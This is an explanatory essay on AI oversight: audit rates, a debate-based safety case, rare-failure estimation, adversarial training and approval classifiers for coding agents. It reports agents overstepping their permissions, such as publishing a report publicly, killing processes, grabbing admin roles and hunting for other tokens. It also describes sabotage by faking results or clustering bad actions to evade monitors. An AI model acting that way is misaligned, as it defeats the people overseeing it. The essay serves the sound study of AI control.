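More audits raise the second term and lower the first. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives

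ε = √(δM / (cT))

and a minimum cost of 2√(δMcT) − δM. With M = 200, δ = $5, c = $1 and T = 1 million, the best rate is about 3.2%. The audits cost about $31,600 and the errors about $30,600, for a total of about $62,000. Asking the human every time would cost $1 million.

| Harm per error | Best audit rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 0.3% | $6,300 |
| $5 | 3.2% | $62,000 |
| $500 | 32% | $532,000 |
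| $5,000 or more | 100% | $1,000,000 |

At $10,000 per error, the formula gives 141%, which is more than 100%, so every decision should go to the human. The threshold is δ = cT/M, or $5,000 here, at which M errors would cost as much as asking the human about every decision.

A similar square root appears in an older theoretical result by Helmbold and colleagues, which Raman and colleagues restate. The result converts a learner that sees every answer into one that works with apple-tasting feedback. If the original learner makes at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses, the converted one makes at most M₊ + 2√(T·M₋) mistakes on average. The first term of the minimum cost has the same square-root form when δ and c are both 1.

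The best rate falls as the system makes more decisions. Over 100 million decisions, it is 0.3%, and the cost per decision drops from 6.2 cents to 0.6 cents. If new rules keep adding one necessary correction for every 5,000 decisions, the best rate stays at 3.2% and the cost at 6.2 cents, however long the system runs. Even under stable standards, the rate should not fall to zero. One reason, according to Arbital, is that a person who steps in too rarely may forget how to do the job. However, one person can stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day from thousands of machines.

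A developer doesn't need to know M exactly. If M were 800 instead of 200, auditing 3.2% of cases would cost about $154,000, compared with $122,000 at the best rate of 6.3%. The best rate falls as answers become more expensive. At $50 for an informed answer, it is about 0.45% and the total cost is $446,000, compared with $50 million for investigating every case.

The calculation also applies to a thousand errors with one cause, since each error is another chance to catch the fault. At an audit rate of 3.2%, there is practically no chance that all thousand will go unaudited. At 0.5%, the chance is about 0.7% for each fault, so if 200 faults each caused at least a thousand errors, one or two would be expected to go unaudited through the first thousand.

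That protection depends on fast retraining. If each fault recurs 50 more times between the audit and the correction, the extra harm is 200 × 50 × $5 = $50,000. This nearly doubles the total cost but leaves the best audit rate unchanged. Beyond a certain point, a developer therefore gains more from retraining faster than from auditing more.

The derivation assumes that every error costs the same, that harms are additive, and that an audit always reveals the error. It also assumes that one answer corrects a fault completely without creating another, and that M doesn't depend on how often the human answers. If reviewers catch a fault only 80% of the time, and one correct answer is enough to fix it, the best rate rises to 3.5% and the cost to about $70,000. If they catch it 13.6% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did with planted commands, most of the labels are wrong and a model that follows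 them may never correct the fault. By contrast, the formula overstates the harm from faults that recur only a few times.

### A safety case that depends on low stakes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from work led by the UK AI Security Institute, outlines one with low stakes and continued training as premises. In this case, an AI company uses an agent somewhat more capable than its overseers to do the company's own research. The main danger the paper considers is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

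The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and does work that would take people one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. People can't efficiently judge such work directly, so two AI systems debate whether an answer is correct or an action is the right next step. A learned overseer, which is a model that simulates human judgment, decides the winner, and the developers train the agent on the result.

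The safety case has four main claims. First, training has taught the systems to debate about as well as possible. Second, systems that debate this well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases. Third, continued online training keeps the error rate below a chosen limit during use. Fourth, because the stakes are low, an agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

In this scheme, unlike in counterfactual oversight, the learned overseer checks every answer and action, and developers retrain the agent at regular intervals. Checking everything shortens the delay before a correction, but any systematic error in the learned overseer then affects all the training.

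To support the fourth claim, developers would estimate Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could amount to serious sabotage, and show that the agent is unlikely to take that many before the reset. Buhl and colleagues suppose that the agent uses each error to do as much damage as it can.

The risk of sabotage depends heavily on whether the agent's bad actions cluster. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in each run between resets, an average of 10 of them (0.1%) are bad, and sabotage needs 30 bad actions in one run. If bad actions are independent, the chance of 30 or more in a run is about one in four million. If the developer knows only the average, the chance could be as high as one in three, because the agent could take 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others. A low average error rate therefore gives little assurance against an agent that saves its bad actions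 for one run, unless the developer can also limit how they cluster.

Buhl and colleagues discuss several other ways the argument could fail. Online training might make the agent more capable, so it could do serious harm with fewer actions. The agent might write papers that mislead without stating anything false. The resets are meant to stop one run from building on another, but an agent might interfere with them, or separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same model.

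They also require evidence that the people whose judgment the model simulates make few systematic errors, and that the simulation adds few of its own. They exclude questions that depend on value judgments, where they expect more bias, but still think good human input will be among the hardest parts to get. With an imperfect judge, they estimate a total loss on the order of ρk√T + ρε′T, where ε′ is the error rate that remains after training. The second term grows with every decision, so the average loss per decision approaches ρε′ instead of zero.

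Another gap in the argument is that the agent might avoid high-reward strategies during training, so that they are never reinforced. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out robustly, and they conclude that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques. They still think it is worth developing, because early highly capable systems might do essential safety research under conditions careful enough to count as low-stakes.

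## Why high-stakes decisions are harder

Under the low-stakes argument, a learned overseer can make many bad decisions while it learns, because each one does little harm and people can repair the damage. If one decision could publish a company's source code or erase the only copy of its customer records, correction comes too late. When developers audit 1% of decisions, the human has only a 1% chance of reviewing the first such decision before it takes effect. The average loss per decision may still look small over a hundred million decisions, even though the records cannot be recovered.

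On the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano said that deployed systems could probably fail so fast that a guarantee about average behaviour would not limit the harm. His example is a system that works well except that one decision in a quadrillion is to start killing everyone. He groups such rare failures with case shift because both involve situations that the training cases did not include.

### What random testing can establish

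If a model fails on a share p of cases, the chance that n random cases contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the rule of three, this chance drops to 5% when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. After 300 operations without the complication, a surgeon can claim with 95% confidence only that its risk is below 1%.

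| Failure rate to rule out | Labelled cases needed, with no failures | Cost at $1 per answer | Cost at $50 per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $3,000 | $150,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $3 million | $150 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | $3 billion | $150 billion |

One reviewer would need about four working years to judge three million answers at ten seconds each. If the reviewer finds a single failure, the number of answers required rises to about 4.7 million. The labels must also be correct. Anthropic's testers recognized only 13.6% of planted commands, and reviewers who recognized failures at that rate would have to judge about 22 million answers without finding a failure.

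Under a stricter standard, the learned model no longer reduces the number of human judgments needed. Suppose a developer expects T decisions and will accept at most a 1% chance of any catastrophe among them. The failure rate must then be below 0.01/T, and showing this by random testing takes 300T labelled cases, whereas asking the human about every decision would take only T.

Flight software engineers ran into this limit decades ago. Their requirements can be as strict as one failure in a billion flights of one to ten hours, but random testing is practical only for checking failure rates down to about one in 10,000.

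A very low catastrophe rate is still hard to verify when a developer calculates it by multiplying two higher rates. If an agent proposes a catastrophic action once in 10,000 actions and the approval predictor misses 1% of those proposals, one action in a million is a catastrophe. Showing that the predictor misses under 1% takes 300 catastrophic proposals, but the agent would need about three million actions to produce them. The developer can write 300 artificial proposals instead, but the estimate then depends on how closely they resemble real ones.

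Even three million cases provide no evidence about circumstances that none of them contained. For example, an agent might behave badly only when it holds working credentials for a bank's payment system. If the tests never include such credentials, the observed failure rate will be zero however many tests the developer runs. Random audits of real use are better, but they can also miss a circumstance that arises only once.

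The rule of three also doesn't account for anything else the developer knows. If the agent has no network connection, the developer doesn't need three million tests to be confident that it can't upload the source code, because that confidence comes from the missing connection rather than the model's record.

### Searching for a classifier's failures

Developers can also use adversarial training, which means deliberately searching for a model's failures and training the model on them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They defined high-stakes reliability as having no catastrophic failures in use while still doing the intended task well. They assumed that human overseers could recognize a catastrophe in any example but could not check every output.

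The team used fictional injuries as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The team first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled snippets based on fan fiction, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. Contractors wrote examples with injuries that the classifier failed to reject, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and finally contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the classifier's score.

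The final classifier was harder to fool than the original. On average, contractors with the tool needed 26 minutes to fool it, up from 13, and those without the tool needed 44 minutes, up from 20.

On ordinary stories, however, there was no measurable gain. In a random sample of 100,033 snippets, people found 2,447 injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of them. Two misses in a sample of that size are consistent with a true miss rate as high as about 6 in 100,000 snippets, so even this test was too small to establish very high reliability or to rank the classifiers.

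The low miss rate also came from a very strict threshold. The final classifier rejected any continuation that it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of injury, so it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. This hardly affected story quality, because the generator could write another sentence. An approval predictor with that false-positive rate would block about 25% of legitimate commands, compared with 0.4% for Claude Code's auto mode.

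The researchers later said that their first announcement had been too positive and that they regretted the misleading impression. Their training had not reduced the rate of random failures or eliminated the worst ones. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one of them wrote a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the final classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. They suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of their attacks.

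The team did not regard this as proof that the approach fails. The contractors had mostly written examples with borderline injuries, the team had seldom retrained the classifier during the attacks, and the classifier was small. It often failed because it misunderstood the text, which larger models would do less. The team worried most about catastrophes that take skill to cause, such as a model breaking into a data centre and feeding its operators false data. A model able to do that should also be able to recognize it, so the right training might prevent it more easily. The 2022 experiment did not test this idea.

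Apollo Research's 2026 tests of auto mode followed a similar cycle, and the miss rate on synthetic attacks was still 7% afterwards, far above one in a million.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Recent research has made more progress on estimating rare failures than on preventing them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small tests. It measures each prompt's probability of producing a failure, rather than recording whether a failure occurs, because this probability can be above zero even for prompts that seem to do nothing. It then measures how the highest probabilities rise from the top 1% to the top 0.1% of 1,000 prompts, and extends the trend to the worst prompt in 100,000. The forecasts were accurate for behaviours ranging from giving dangerous chemical information to seeking power, but they can be sensitive to which prompts are in the test.

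Importance sampling estimates how often a rare failure occurs by making it common and then correcting for the change. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change the parameters of a copy of an agent until the copy often produces the failure. Each failure counts as p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is the original agent's probability of output y and q(y) is the copy's. Suppose the original fails once in ten million runs and the copy once in ten. In 1,000 runs the copy fails about 100 times, each failure counts as about one millionth, and the estimate is 100 × 0.000001 / 1,000, or one in ten million.

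The method is unreliable if the copy fails in only some of the possible ways. If there are two equally likely ways to fail and the copy almost never fails in one of them, most estimates will be half the true rate. Yang and colleagues therefore also penalize the copy for differing too much from the original.

The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for one family of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, after accounting for the training of the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. Estimates this rough can still distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

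These tests used models of up to about 2.6 billion parameters, fixed prompts and failures whose true rate was known. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of training a copy. They keep shifting effort towards partial outputs whose internal representations suggest that the failure is near, and they report better efficiency on safety-related tasks, including with modern large models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that one kind of estimator mostly overestimated rare events, so errors in the other direction are possible too. The paper proposes a scoring rule that lets developers penalize underestimates and overestimates differently.

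All these methods need a way to recognize the failure. A program can check whether an output contains a certain word, but checking whether an output "deleted something the user would have wanted to keep" requires judgment. If a learned overseer makes that judgment, a search for failures will also find acceptable outputs that the overseer wrongly classifies as failures, and the estimate will leave out failures that the overseer can't recognize. The methods are therefore most useful for dangers that developers can already define.

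### Keeping a person on the consequential decisions

If no test can show that a learned overseer is reliable enough, developers can reserve high-stakes decisions for people. They can refer certain categories of decision to a person, refer the decisions the model is uncertain about, or delay potentially harmful actions until someone has had time to object.

Reserving a category of actions means the model may never approve them. Claude Code's auto mode reserves sending code or secrets externally, and Anthropic lets organizations add their own categories. Somebody must think of each category beforehand, and the system must recognize each case. Such cases can look ordinary at first, as three actions that auto mode blocked inside Anthropic show. One agent, after its upload to an internal drive failed, tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to kill processes across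 about 2,000 computing units, along with training jobs that were using hundreds of processors. A third, which had to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to use a role with full administrative control.

Asking when the model is uncertain needs no list of categories, but it assumes that the model is uncertain in the cases that matter. Confidence describes the chance of an error and not its cost. If a wrong approval costs δ, a careful human answer costs c, and the model gives a probability P that the overseer would refuse, asking is worthwhile when

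P > c/δ

If asking the human costs $50 (c) and taking an action they would have refused costs $500 (δ), the developer should ask whenever the chance of refusal exceeds 10%. If δ is $5 million, the threshold is one in 100,000. The developer therefore needs to know the stakes to set the threshold. At the higher stakes, the developer would also need about 300,000 labelled cases without a refusal to confirm that the refusal rate among cases the model calls safe is below the threshold.

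Delaying actions or making them reversible restores the conditions of the low-stakes argument. The system can move deleted files to a store that keeps them for 30 days, or hold a large payment overnight. Developers can apply such a rule to every deletion, so the model doesn't have to predict which files matter. But somebody has to notice the mistake in time. Hiding the files at once and erasing them later works better than postponing the whole deletion, because the people who use the files will notice they are missing. The approach fails for actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a password, so developers still have to identify those actions.

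### When a learned model sorts decisions by their stakes

Each of these arrangements depends on someone or something recognizing when the stakes are high. For an agent that can run any command, another learned model often does this, and it can fail in the same way as the approval predictor. Anthropic lists honest mistakes about what an action will affect among the reasons agents do harm, as when an agent believes a shared resource is a test copy. A model that sorts actions by their stakes could make the same mistake.

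People also disagree about which actions are serious. In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases involving remote code execution, leaked secrets or uploads to outsiders. The figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it classed them as not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with that classification.

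Recognizing danger may be easier than predicting approval. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. A system that sent every dangerous action to a person, regardless of inferred consent, would have caught those. The cautious first stage of auto mode could serve this purpose, since it missed only 6.6% of overeager actions, compared with 17% for the full system. But it would also stop 850 of every 10,000 harmless actions instead of 40, which would bring back much of the fatigue that auto mode was meant to prevent.

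Restricted permissions avoid much of this problem because whoever issues the credentials for a production database judges the stakes once. But these restrictions can fail too. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings and files for other access tokens, which might have belonged to a different task.

### Whether the human is the better fallback

Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although its own testers missed 86% of planted dangers. It explains that auto mode replaces having no checks or approving requests out of habit, and is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. A person may also know things that aren't in the record, such as that a customer is in the middle of a launch.

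Suppose the model that sorts by stakes overlooks 5% of dangerous actions, which then go through, and the approval predictor alone would miss 17% in total, including that 5%. The share of dangerous actions that get through depends on who reviews the rest:

| Arrangement | Reviewer misses 5% | Reviewer misses 86%, like the testers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval predictor decides alone | 17% | 17% |
| Person decides in its place | 10% | 87% |
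| Both must approve | 6% | 15% |

The last row assumes that the person and the predictor make independent mistakes. Replacing the predictor with an inattentive person is far worse than keeping the predictor. Letting the person veto what the predictor approves can only reduce the number of misses. In Anthropic's study the veto would have added little, since 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have passed the classifier alone and 110 would have passed both checks. The reviewer can't bring any figure below 5%, because the actions that the first model missed never reach the reviewer.

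Fewer requests should help reviewers stay careful, since the testers' performance declined as prompts accumulated. Too many requests also lead people to switch the checks off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. But the testers missed most of the dangers even early in a session, so reducing the number of requests is not enough.

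Reviewers also need enough information to judge a request. They reject an agent's plans at a much higher rate than its individual commands, perhaps partly because commands often don't state a purpose, as plans do. A useful request would describe what the action changes, whether anyone can undo it, who else uses the resource and which of the user's words seem to authorize it. Auto mode already gives its classifier some of these facts and could show them to the reviewer too.

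Reviewers need time to call the team that owns the data, without being penalized for making the agent wait. If a decision has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong and an error could cost $1 million, a reviewer who catches 95% of errors prevents an expected loss of $950, well above the $50 price of an informed answer. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors prevents an expected loss of $136.

No published test shows that people catch most dangers when they get few, well-explained requests. A company could test its own reviewers by occasionally showing them a dangerous command that would never run, as Anthropic's study did. If the reviewers caught all 60 of 60 such commands, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that they miss under 5% of commands like those. Telling reviewers about the test may also help by making them pay more attention.

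### Small decisions that add up and errors that repeat

Sorting decisions by their individual stakes misses harm that comes from many decisions together. An agent with a limit of $100 per purchase can spend $180,000 in 2,000 purchases of $90. An agent can also copy a confidential database one record at a time, with each request looking like an ordinary lookup.

Auto mode addresses part of this by treating a chain of joined commands as one action, and by judging a script by what it will do when it runs. Dividing work among several agents makes the overall effect harder to see, because a helper agent gets its instructions from another agent and not from the user. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when an agent delegates work, and again when the helper returns, to review everything it did. If the classifier finds a problem in this second review, it only adds a warning, and the helper's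 actions have already happened.

A counter that keeps a running total outside the model is harder to evade. It can track the money spent, the data sent out or the number of backups remaining, and alert a person when the total crosses a limit. The developer has to choose what to count, and harm that no counter covers can still build up slowly.

Errors also add up when one model judges millions of cases. If N decisions each have a probability p of error, and any two errors have correlation r, the variance of the number of errors is

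N·p·(1 − p)·(1 + (N − 1)·r)

A model that makes a million decisions with an error rate of 0.1% is expected to make 1,000 errors. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 32, so the total will almost certainly be close to 1,000. If the correlation between errors is 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 3,160, though the average error rate stays the same. Most versions of the model would then make few errors, but an occasional one would make many thousands, perhaps all on the same kind of file on the same day.

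Copies of a learned model share the same errors, so an attacker who finds a wording that fools the model can use it on every machine that runs it. Human reviewers' errors are correlated too, since they share training and get tired at the same hours, but a thousand reviewers are unlikely to all misread a command in the same way. A second opinion from the same model also helps little. Two independent checks that each miss 17% of dangers would together miss 2.9%, but two identical checks would still miss 17%. An advantage of shared errors is that one correction fixes every copy at once, which staff training can't do for human reviewers.

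Christiano describes a slower version of this risk on AXRP. Suppose an AI system fakes figures to pass a weekly review, and its developers respond by judging its work after a month instead. This prevents the failures they have already seen, but not those that are more elaborate or take longer to appear. If people rely on other AI systems to check the work, and all the systems aim only to pass review, the systems could fail together and people might be unable to reverse the damage.

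Developers can limit how far a shared error spreads by giving a new version to 1% of users first and by stopping all copies when, for instance, total deletions across all machines rise well above their usual rate. These measures work when damage builds up over hours or days, but not when even the first error is intolerable. In that case, a person has to approve the action beforehand, or the agent must be unable to take it.
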